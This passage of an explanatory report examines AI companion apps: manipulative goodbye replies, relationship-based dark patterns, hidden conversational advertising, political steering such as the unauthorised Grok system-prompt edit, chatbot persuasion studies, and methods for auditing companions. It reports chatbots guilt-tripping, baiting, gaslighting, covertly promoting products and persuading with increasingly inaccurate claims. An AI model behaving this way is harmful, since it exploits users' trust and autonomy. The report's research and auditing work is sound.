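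| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Line in the experiment (shortened) | Average time spent after it | Average messages sent after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | "Goodbye and take care." | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggesting that she is leaving too soon | 34.2% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | 21.1% | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
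| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hinting at something she will miss | 15.5% | "I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 13.4% | "Grabs you by the arm" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Carrying on as if she had not said goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | – | – |

Every line kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The summary's figure of up to fourteen times as much engagement is so large because people who got the neutral farewell sent almost nothing afterwards. In absolute terms, the most effective line added about 80 seconds and three messages. That is a small delay for one person, but an app with millions of users could cause it many times a day.

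Participants rated their curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment just after Jessie's reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint. Anger explained why people sent more messages and words after the manipulative lines, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests short bursts of protest. Politeness also played a part. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. One person who had just been grabbed by the arm offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

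A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared five minutes of earlier conversation with fifteen, and the hint worked equally well after both. A companion evidently doesn't need a long relationship to delay someone's departure. But the experiment can't show how the same words affect someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year. Guilt in particular might affect that person more.

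The role-play lines are easier to defend than the hint. People also say "don't go yet", some users want a clingy vampire character, and the participants had not chosen Jessie or her personality, as real users choose a character. The hint is manipulation rather than persuasion, because the companion withholds information just when the user is trying to leave, and enjoyment was no higher among the people who received it.

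### What it costs the company

If manipulation drove users away, companies would have a reason to stop. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app and rated how they would react, on scales from 0 to 100. The average intention to stop using the app was 45.6 after a neutral farewell, 73.8 after the physical restraint and 70.0 after the line about existing solely for the user. People who read those two lines were also more willing to warn others about the app and more likely to think that the company deserved to be sued.

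The hint produced no such backlash. Participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral line, but their intention to leave was 43.0, slightly below the neutral figure, and they were no more inclined to complain. These are answers about an imaginary app rather than real cancellations, but they suggest that users react against the crudest lines and not against the one that keeps them longest. An examiner who relies on user complaints would therefore probably find the line about the grabbed arm but miss the "one more thing" hint.

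### Pressure to pay

The goodbye is only one moment in a relationship. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, describe a wider family of designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to make users serve the product's interests instead of their own. They drew on interviews and diaries from people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and their own test conversations with Character.AI characters. They list seven patterns:

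- baiting, such as accusing a user of not really loving the companion, so that she has to defend herself;
- isolating, such as telling her that her family would not understand;
- manufacturing intimacy, by treating an ordinary remark as a daring confession;
- endless coaxing, with a new question or offer at the end of every reply;
- soliciting care, with lines like "Don't abandon me";
- excessive validation, as when a companion told a user that giving up easily was really a strength;
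- gaslighting, or making a user doubt her own judgement, as when a character questioned whether she needed her psychiatric medication.

Baiting has the clearest connection to payment. One user said that "when we argue, the free conversation limit gets used up really quickly", and that carrying on then costs money. A daily limit on free messages is an ordinary way to charge, but if the companion starts the quarrel that uses up the limit, the user ends up paying to make peace. The company may not have planned this, since a model could have learned to quarrel from romantic fiction.

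Many of the other links to revenue in the paper are hypothetical. For example, Hiniker and colleagues imagine a premium companion that shares its darkest secrets with subscribers. They also did not count how often each pattern occurs, so their list is better for deciding what to look for than for estimating how common each pattern is.

When the legal scholar Claire Boine tried Replika, it took sixteen messages for a blurred selfie to lead to a subscription offer. The offer relies on curiosity, as in the farewell experiment, but here the user has to pay to satisfy it. Boine tested only one version of the app, once, and Replika has changed since. In January 2025, advocacy groups filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleging that Replika's marketing was deceptive and that its design encouraged emotional dependence. That September,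 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to report on child safety. According to PPC Land, the orders also covered how the companies make money and measure engagement.

*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) cites a news report about a married man whose wife found out he had spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend through in-app purchases. We can't tell from the sum alone whether anyone pressured him, since people spend as much on other hobbies.

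An examiner can learn more from what came just before each offer than from the amount asked for. An app that asks for money after the fiftieth message of the day, whatever the subject, is charging for conversation. If the offers come mostly after a quarrel, a confession or the start of a sexual scene, the timing probably depends on the user's emotions. To check this, an examiner can send the same number of messages from two otherwise identical accounts, one discussing the weather and the other a break-up, and record when each receives an offer and how much of its free allowance remains.

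### How an advertisement gets into a reply

Conversational advertising can be harder to recognize than a subscription offer because it puts the sales pitch into the chatbot's replies, where it can pass for advice. Companies had published little about how they would do this, so Tang, Sun and colleagues built a working system on top of OpenAI's models (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024).

A language model assigned each user message to one of 25 broad topics, then to one of 576 narrower ones. It also used the chat history to compile a profile of the user's likely age, occupation, interests and personality. The software then picked a product at random from ten candidates for the topic, to imitate an auction among advertisers, and kept it until the conversation moved on. It instructed the chatbot to work the product into its answer where relevant, using the profile to personalise the pitch. The system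 also had a setting for how often advertisements should appear. In a sample of 1,000 real ChatGPT requests, 433 answers mentioned the chosen product.

A companion would need few changes to run such a system. If a woman writes that she is exhausted, her message signals when to advertise and what kind of product to offer. An auction then selects the sleep app whose maker bids highest. The companion's memory holds months of details about her bad nights, whereas Tang's profiles came from half an hour at most. Its persona lets it word the ad as a friend would.

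Ordinary quality checks might not reveal any of this. On six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, the chatbot with advertisements scored within three percentage points of the one without, and slightly higher on two. But another language model, used as a judge, rated the replies of the chatbot with advertisements lower in every category.

### Whether people notice

Tang and colleagues tried the system on 179 American adults, who thought they were evaluating a chatbot's personality. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements, running on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. Over about half an hour, the participants planned meals, drafted letters and then chatted freely. Chatbots with advertisements mentioned products about eight times per conversation.

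Between 67% and 88% of the people who saw advertisements noticed products or brands, depending on the version, but fewer realised they were seeing advertising. One saw two online learning companies mentioned and assumed they were simply popular and trustworthy. Others took the sponsored links for references, which made the answers look better researched. People rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than the one with no advertisements.

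The label was a small "Sponsored" link below the reply. About half of the people who had it did not notice it, and only three or four clicked on it. Overall, participants still found the labelled chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive than the unlabelled one. Many more people asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. One reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no. An examiner can ask a companion the same question, but a denial would not prove that it isn't being paid to advertise.

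In another conversation, the software put a design company's product into a teacher's job application, in a sentence about how she prepared her classes. The advertisement would read to a prospective employer as her own words. A companion that helps someone write to a sister or an ex-husband could do the same.

The study provides weaker evidence about what people did. It had about 30 participants per version and measured no purchases. Twenty-one people said they would follow some of the chatbot's suggestions, but this count includes people who had seen no advertising. The chatbot also advertised at every relevant opportunity, which probably made its advertisements easier to spot than those of a system that advertised less often.

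### Whether it changes what they choose

A newer and much larger study did measure choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book, which they believed they would receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to a shopping chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026.

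| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

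Accuracy here is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Random choice would have led about 20% of people to a sponsored book. A chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first led about as many people to one as a search engine did, so the chat format itself made little difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of those participants said they had noticed any bias.

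The warning and labels lowered the share by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A plainer statement of purpose might work better, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent made a chatbot less persuasive on policy questions. Hiding the promotion lost the advertiser some sales because the chatbot had to promote the books less forcefully. The hidden version still led about twice as many people to sponsored books as would be expected by chance.

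The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, but in most conversations that ended in a sponsored choice, the chatbot had also raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. The models chose their own tactics, so this correlation doesn't show that the tactics caused the choices. An examiner who searches only for praise of the sleep app could miss a companion that keeps finding small faults with competing apps or with seeing a doctor.

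Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots created real conviction, but their argument seems weak. Participants could swap their book for one dollar, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Only about five percentage points fewer kept theirs after learning which books were sponsored. But around two thirds of all participants took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so many of them can't have cared much which book they had picked. People may resist a chatbot's persuasion more when choosing a loan or a medicine.

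Neither experiment tested a companion, so the 61% figure is not an estimate for companions. The participants used the chatbot once, for a task, and had no attachment to it. Trust built up over months could make a companion's recommendations more effective, or the user could learn over that time to recognise a pitch.

### What companies have deployed

In spring 2026, Figueroa wrote that companion apps had not fully adopted conversational advertising, and he warned that it could become normal if it grew unchecked. The evidence since then supports both points.

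Advertising beside companion chats is well established. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, and Character.AI began to push both subscriptions and advertising harder in 2025, according to Yicai. Companies now also sell advertising inside chats. The start-up Kontext raised $10 million in April 2025 to place ads in AI conversations based on what the user is discussing. That December, PubMatic, which runs automated sales of advertising space, let its buyers purchase this space through Kontext. In June 2026, the advertising company Taboola began offering its own system to outside chatbot developers. PPC Land, which reports all three moves, also cites a forecast by the research firm EMARKETER that more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 will go to ads next to AI content rather than inside conversations.

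Ad space "inside" a chat can mean a labelled box between two messages or a product named in the companion's own sentence, and only the second presents the ad as the companion's words. Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot that appears among a user's friends in the contact list, is a partial precedent. Tang and colleagues named it in 2024 as a chatbot into which a company had integrated advertising. This is not a documented case of a companion app passing off a paid recommendation as a friend's advice, but the technology, the sellers and the financial need all exist, which is a good reason to test for it.

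A company can also profit from what a user confides without advertising in the chat. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its apps. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, politics, health or sexual orientation to target advertisements. If a user tells a Meta chatbot that she has taken up hiking to get over a separation, she might see advertisements for boots on Instagram the next day. Every reply could be free of steering, so an examiner who read only the transcript would find nothing. The examiner would have to compare the advertisements shown to accounts whose chats contained different personal details.

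OpenAI chose to show advertisements in ChatGPT. The rules it announced in January 2026 place them below the answer, separate and labelled. OpenAI promised that advertisers would neither influence the answers nor see the conversations, and that no advertisements would appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics. An outsider can test part of this by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and checking whether the answers favour the advertisers. The rule on sensitive subjects is harder to apply to companionship, because someone who tells ChatGPT every evening that she is lonely may be discussing her mental health or just her day, and OpenAI uses software to classify the conversation.

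## Checking for political and ideological steering

OpenAI promised to keep advertisements away from political conversations, but a companion can have a political slant without any advertising. Suppose a woman asks her companion why so many people are crossing the border. If the answer is slanted, the company's owner may have ordered it, a government may require it, or it may come from the model's training, perhaps at another company in another country. The companion's maker would know about the owner's order or the law, but might not know about a slant that came with the model.

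### How Grok's instructions changed

Grok is a general chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and people on the social network X can call it into public conversations. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Users noticed because the claims were unrelated to their questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt early that morning without authorisation. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its own policies.

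Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to prevent edits without review, to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock and to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It didn't say who made the edit or exactly what it contained. When users asked Grok, it produced a plausible version of the instruction, but a chatbot can invent such an account.

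This was the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The Decoder (2025) also reports that in May Grok cast doubt on the historical consensus about the Holocaust's death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the edit was responsible. So even after xAI publicly admitted that someone had tampered with the prompt, outsiders could not tell which of Grok's political replies the tampering had caused.

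In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public replies. This time xAI blamed an update rather than an employee. It said the update had accidentally restored old instructions, including ones to keep replies engaging and not to worry about offending the politically correct, and that Grok then echoed extremist posts in the conversations it joined. An instruction to be engaging sounds harmless, and many companion makers could have written it.

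xAI began selling companion characters in the Grok app that same month. The incidents described here all involved the bot on X, and they are not evidence that anyone has steered the characters politically. They do show that a few lines of text can change a chatbot's politics overnight, and xAI writes the instructions for its characters too.

The May edit was also unusually easy to catch because it affected unrelated questions and Grok answered in public, where thousands of people could compare its replies. An instruction that applied only when someone mentioned South Africa would have attracted less attention. In a private companion chat, the user might be the only person who saw the result. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) published a similar warning that watchdogs can't track personalised political messages if each one has a single reader. E-International Relations' *AI Companions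 and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* argues that companions would suit covert influence better than social media does, because propaganda on social media is public and a companion can present its message as care. The article discusses what governments could do, but does not document a case in which one has done it.

### One Chinese rule that protects users and limits opinions

A government can openly shape a companion's politics by law. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and four other Chinese agencies issued rules for human-like AI services, called the Interim Measures. They took effect on 15 July and apply to services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

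Several articles of the regulation address the kinds of pressure that researchers have found in Western companion apps. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, shows that operators may not flatter users into emotional dependence or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights. When a user asks to leave, the operator must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. Article 10 also forbids operators from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

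Article 8, which bans flattery and manipulation, also bans content that harms the nation's honour, promotes "historical nihilism" or violates core socialist values. Historical nihilism is the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The core socialist values are an official list of twelve, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Article 11 applies the same values to training data, so the rules affect what a model learns as well as what it may output.

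Suppose a woman in Chengdu tells her companion that her late father lost his job for joining the 1989 protests, and asks whether he was right to go. The Measures forbid the operator to exploit her grief to push her into a harmful purchase, but they also forbid an answer that officials would regard as historical nihilism. If the companion replies that she must miss him and asks what he liked to cook, she may think it is being tactful when the operator is complying with the law.

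When a law bans one side of an argument, the companion can only give the other side or change the subject, even though no article orders companions to praise the government. The ban on manipulation would probably not help the woman in Chengdu, because it covers decisions that harm a user's lawful rights, and the Measures don't treat hearing only the approved history as a harm. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI, but don't have to tell them which subjects the companion avoids.

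There is a case for putting both kinds of rule in one law. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Measures with the New York and California laws. It argues that the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users decide how close to get to it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach recognises that users are vulnerable and builds values into the design. This is a fair criticism of the idea that a companion can be neutral, since a company that trains for engagement has also chosen a value. But users who object to a company's choice can leave for a competitor, whereas in China the competitor has to follow the same content rules.

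The rule is public, which makes this steering less covert than a secret edit to a prompt. Many Chinese users probably assume that their companions have political limits, but they can't tell whether a limit affected a particular reply.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the fines at about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to about $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. Operators face a much bigger threat from regulators, who can order a service to stop, and from app stores, which must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. A companion maker therefore has good reason to block more than the law requires.

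Operators must send regulators a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the company handles its training data. Provincial authorities review the reports every year, but the Measures don't require operators to publish them. Chinese regulators may therefore learn much more than users do about how a company shapes its companion's political replies. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the protection of individuals' rights among the Measures' aims, and the same inspectors are responsible for both.

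### Leanings that come with the model

The Measures probably don't apply to companies that operate from outside China, according to Latham & Watkins. They can still affect companions built abroad, because many Chinese developers publish open models that anyone can download and build on. China's earlier rules on generative AI already regulated training data and content, so a foreign company's companion built on such a model could have a political slant even if the company's own instructions contain nothing political.

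In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that refused many questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or answered with the Chinese government's position. It did this even when people ran it on their own computers, so the restrictions were in the model itself and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website. A month later, the American search company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer such questions, so a developer that knows about the restrictions can train against them. A companion maker that retrains a model to flirt or tell stories has no particular reason to remove them. But R1 is a general model, and an examiner has to ask a companion built on it the same questions to find out whether it has kept the restrictions.

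Models from other countries have leanings too. E-International Relations describes chatbots that explained American support for Israel differently depending on where their developers were based. European chatbots emphasised economic incentives such as arms deals, and Chinese ones emphasised an American desire for global dominance. A user who sees only one of these explanations could mistake it for plain background.

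A chatbot can also argue more accurately for one side even when its instructions are even-handed. In one line of research, chatbots were told to argue for election candidates and to stay factual. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that, across several countries and models, the chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. A companion maker who offered a conservative character and a progressive one, with matching instructions, might unintentionally give their users different amounts of misinformation.

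Some patterns help an examiner tell these causes apart. If one product changes its political answers overnight while others built on the same model stay the same, someone has probably edited its instructions or filters. If the underlying model gives the same slanted answers without a system prompt, the companion maker probably inherited them. If competing companies in one country avoid the same subjects but their foreign versions discuss them, the law is a likely reason. None of these patterns is conclusive. A company may apply one country's restrictions everywhere because maintaining two versions costs more, and an owner may have chosen a model because they liked its slant.

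### How far a conversation moves political opinions

A slanted companion matters more if it can change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

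In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. They also tested chatbot persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up with newer models by a partly overlapping team. It compared chatbots with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

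| Experiment | Conversation | Average shift on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | About nine minutes on a British policy issue | 9.4 points |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Three rounds of messages about a presidential candidate | 2 to 3 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | A conversation about a leading candidate | About 10 points among opponents |
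| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts | A conversation about legalising psychedelics | More than 10 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 14 minutes on a British policy issue | About 13 points |

These are points on a rating scale, so a shift of ten does not mean that a tenth of voters changed sides. In Canada and Poland, however, roughly one respondent in ten did change how they said they would vote, one of the researchers told AFP, as reported in The Star's *Studies* (2025). The American effects were smaller and uneven. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Vargiu and Nai compare these effects with political advertising, which realistic estimates suggest shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

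The 2026 study found that chatbots were more persuasive than every group of humans. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points. The elite debaters moved them by 8.3, still less than the chatbots, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. Chatbots also influenced behaviour, raising more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did in the same kind of text conversation.

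The two British studies share several researchers and much of their method, so the second is not an independent replication. It does show that the effect persisted with newer models and stronger human competition.

### What made the chatbots persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies in 2025 by giving AI models different instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner asks about people's experiences and listens without judging, did worse than the plain instruction. So did moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

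This is somewhat reassuring about companions, because deep canvassing is probably the closest of these strategies to how a companion talks, and few people want twenty-five factual claims about housing policy from a companion. But the participants were talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. Sympathetic listening might work better for a companion whose user already believes it cares about her.

The researchers also tried the selection method that Chai had used to keep people talking, but picked the reply most likely to change the person's mind from at least twelve candidates. In the version of the paper that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*, this added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models, which was 7.3 points without it. It raised a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An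 operator therefore wouldn't need one of the best models to steer its users' politics. One that already ranks replies by engagement could rank them by persuasion instead, though it would first need examples of conversations that had changed people's minds.

A supplier's ordinary update can also change how politically persuasive a companion is. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. OpenAI had trained the two versions differently, but nothing suggests that it was aiming for political persuasion. A company that built its companion on GPT-4o could have received a more persuasive model without asking for one.

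Making the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, the researchers rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. When they told the March version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and that almost 30% of its claims would be false.

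The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. A model that the researchers told to make things up was no more convincing than one with the standard instruction to provide information. The false claims more likely appeared because a chatbot trying to produce many claims runs out of good ones. Fact-checking can therefore reveal that a companion is trying hard to persuade, but a steered companion could stick to true statements and leave out the inconvenient ones.

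The 2026 study gives another reason to doubt that the largest effects would carry over to companions. The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half each. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it lost about four points and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Companions often send short messages and imitate someone typing, so they would probably lose much of that advantage too. Even so, a companion as persuasive as a coached debating champion would give its owner considerable political influence.

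### Whether attachment makes persuasion stronger

The political experiments used short conversations with unfamiliar chatbots, and none tested whether a relationship makes people easier to persuade. The argument that it does rests mainly on trust. People may be less likely to dispute a political claim when it comes from a companion that comforted them the night before than when they read it in a campaign leaflet. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a situation in which people trust an AI that seems supportive while it pursues goals that conflict with their own. The paper classifies political propaganda as one of the harms, alongside hidden advertising, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

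This is plausible, and some of what users report fits it. For example, many of Elon University's respondents trusted AI's advice, and one woman told Lee and colleagues that she had left her religion partly because of her companion. But she might already have been leaving and found a companion that would listen. Surveys and interviews can't separate those explanations.

The closest evidence on memory comes from studies that tailored arguments to the individual. In some of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each participant's opinion and reasons for it. In others, they also trained it on details such as age, gender and party. Across all these methods, personalisation added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more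 persuasive than a generic one.

Both results count against the common fear that a chatbot becomes far more persuasive once it knows who someone is. They are weaker evidence about companions, because the experiments used personal details to choose arguments and didn't test using them to choose when to make those arguments. A companion could do that if it knew, for example, that a user always gives in after a quarrel with her brother, or that she is most anxious about money on Sunday nights.

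Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain in persuasion from messages that drew people into an exchange. In the 2025 British experiments, by contrast, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts smaller studies. Their sample was large enough to detect modest differences, which is a reason to give their result more weight, but it measures the effect of conversation, not of a long acquaintance.

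Evidence on length of use is even more limited. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues compared only five minutes of conversation with fifteen. Neither is long enough to create much attachment, and staying for another message is a much smaller change than changing a political opinion.

An experiment could help show whether attachment to a companion makes people easier to persuade. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a companion that keeps a memory of past conversations or one that starts afresh each day. After two months, both companions would make the same political argument, and a third group would hear it from a chatbot they had never used. If the companion with a memory changed people's views most, especially among those who felt closest to it, attachment would be a likely cause. Comparing existing companion users with everyone else would be easier but much less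 informative, since people who grow attached to chatbots may differ from others in how easily they change their minds.

Such a study would also have to hide its purpose from participants until the end. According to Nature Asia, the people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas a steered companion would give no warning. The companion might be more effective because users wouldn't expect persuasion, but it might also have to argue less forcefully to stay hidden, as the shopping chatbots did when they concealed their promotion of sponsored books. An ethics committee would have good reason to hesitate before approving two months of concealed political persuasion, which may partly explain why such evidence is hard to get.

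### Reasons to expect less

Much of the measured effect wears off within a month. About a third of the shift that Lin and colleagues measured remained a month later, which would leave an American participant less than one point from where she started. In the British study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a nine-point shift would shrink to between three and four points.

A companion can return to the subject every evening, so the effect of a single conversation may understate its influence. But the effects are unlikely to add up indefinitely. In the British experiments, people who disagreed with a position at the start moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants, which suggests that people move less once they have begun to agree. Outside an experiment, a user also hears from her family, the news and the other side's campaign.

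The user may not want to talk about politics, either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long, fact-filled discussions were the most persuasive, and that people may not sit through them outside a paid survey. A companion has one advantage over a campaign, because its user is already talking to it. But she came to talk about her day, and an operator that turned every conversation to immigration would soon annoy her.

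People also tend to choose companions they find agreeable. Someone who picks or writes a patriotic soldier as her companion already knows roughly what opinions to expect, and her own views may then harden without anyone steering her. Training on users' approval tends to make companions more agreeable still, since one that contradicts people about politics will probably get fewer hearts. An operator that wanted to change its users' politics would be working against that training.

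That makes a companion more likely to reinforce its user's views than to change them, but reinforcement still has political effects. In the American election experiment, participants who talked to a chatbot that favoured their own candidate became more supportive of that candidate, though the chatbots shifted the views of the candidate's opponents more. A companion that agrees with its user every night could gradually make her views more extreme while seeming only to be kind. Testing a companion only with neutral questions would miss this, because the slant would depend on what the user had already told it.

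A private operator also risks being found out. xAI had to explain itself within two days of the May edit, and a similar scandal would do more damage to a companion app, because its users are paying for something they believe is on their side. Many of them compare notes in online communities, where they would quickly discuss a sudden political turn. This risk deters companies that depend on subscriptions from crude steering. It is a weaker deterrent against a slow change that affects only some users, and an owner who cares more about political influence than revenue may accept the risk. An operator in China has an incentive to steer, because regulators can shut down its service if its companions stray from the permitted political line.

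## Testing a companion from outside

An outsider who suspects steering can talk to a companion many times under controlled conditions and measure its replies. This method, called a behavioural audit, needs no help from the operator, which is useful when the operator is suspected of the steering. But it shows only how the companion behaves, so the auditor has to infer any instructions, training or payments behind that behaviour.

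### Designing the audit

The examiner should start with a suspicion specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "The companion names a certain sleep app more often to lonely users than to other tired users," rather than "The companion is manipulative." A specific suspicion determines how to set up the test accounts and what to count. Writing the plan down before collecting any replies stops the examiner from picking out whichever difference looks worst afterwards. Timoneda deposited a public plan for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) before testing six chatbots on political questions.

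The next step is to write user profiles that differ in only one respect. The lonely user and her counterpart should have the same age, job and trouble sleeping, send the same number of messages and ask the same final question. Timoneda's simulated users all followed a script of seven messages, from a greeting to a thank-you, in which only the political opinions changed. The users then asked the same question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The same method can compare left-wing with right-wing users. Comparing paying with free users is harder because subscribers may also get a different model.

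Harmless details make good controls. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested whether saved facts about users change the sources that chatbots cite, and included the fact that the user keeps a houseplant. If the houseplant had changed the citations as much as a political fact did, the content of the political fact would not have been the cause. Timoneda used pineapple on pizza as a control, and all six systems shifted towards the user's taste. A companion that agrees with conservatives about taxes may therefore be agreeing with users whatever their views.

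A companion also needs time to build a memory. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had each simulated user hold 40 getting-to-know-you exchanges with Replika before raising anything sensitive, because companion apps often treat new accounts differently. An examiner studying attachment should spread the conversations over days or weeks, at the same hours for both profiles. At the end, she can ask the companion what it knows about the user. If it has no record of the user's loneliness, she may not have tested the difference she intended to.

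Each profile needs several accounts, since the operator may be testing different versions on different users, as Meta did with its characters. The examiner should assign profiles to accounts at random and alternate between profiles, so that an update halfway through affects both groups. Some accounts should be exact duplicates. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, used pairs of accounts with the same name, age and behaviour to measure how much the platform varied by itself. The examiner should also avoid using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because the operator may train on those ratings.

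The people who classify the replies should not know which profile received them, so someone may have to delete lines that reveal the profile. The classifiers also need written rules for awkward cases, such as when a companion names the app only to advise against it. Refusals should have their own category.

For a baseline, the examiner can ask the same questions from an account where she has told the companion nothing about the user. If she knows which model the companion runs on, she can also put the questions to that model without the companion's instructions. She should repeat the test after every announced update, and occasionally in between, since operators don't announce every update.

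### How sure a difference is

Here is an invented example. An examiner holds 500 conversations as lonely users and 500 as users who are identical except that they are not lonely. The sleep app comes up in 30 conversations with the lonely users (6%) and 10 with the others (2%), a difference of 4 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a difference, is

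√(0.06 × 0.94 / 500 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.0123, or 1.23 points.

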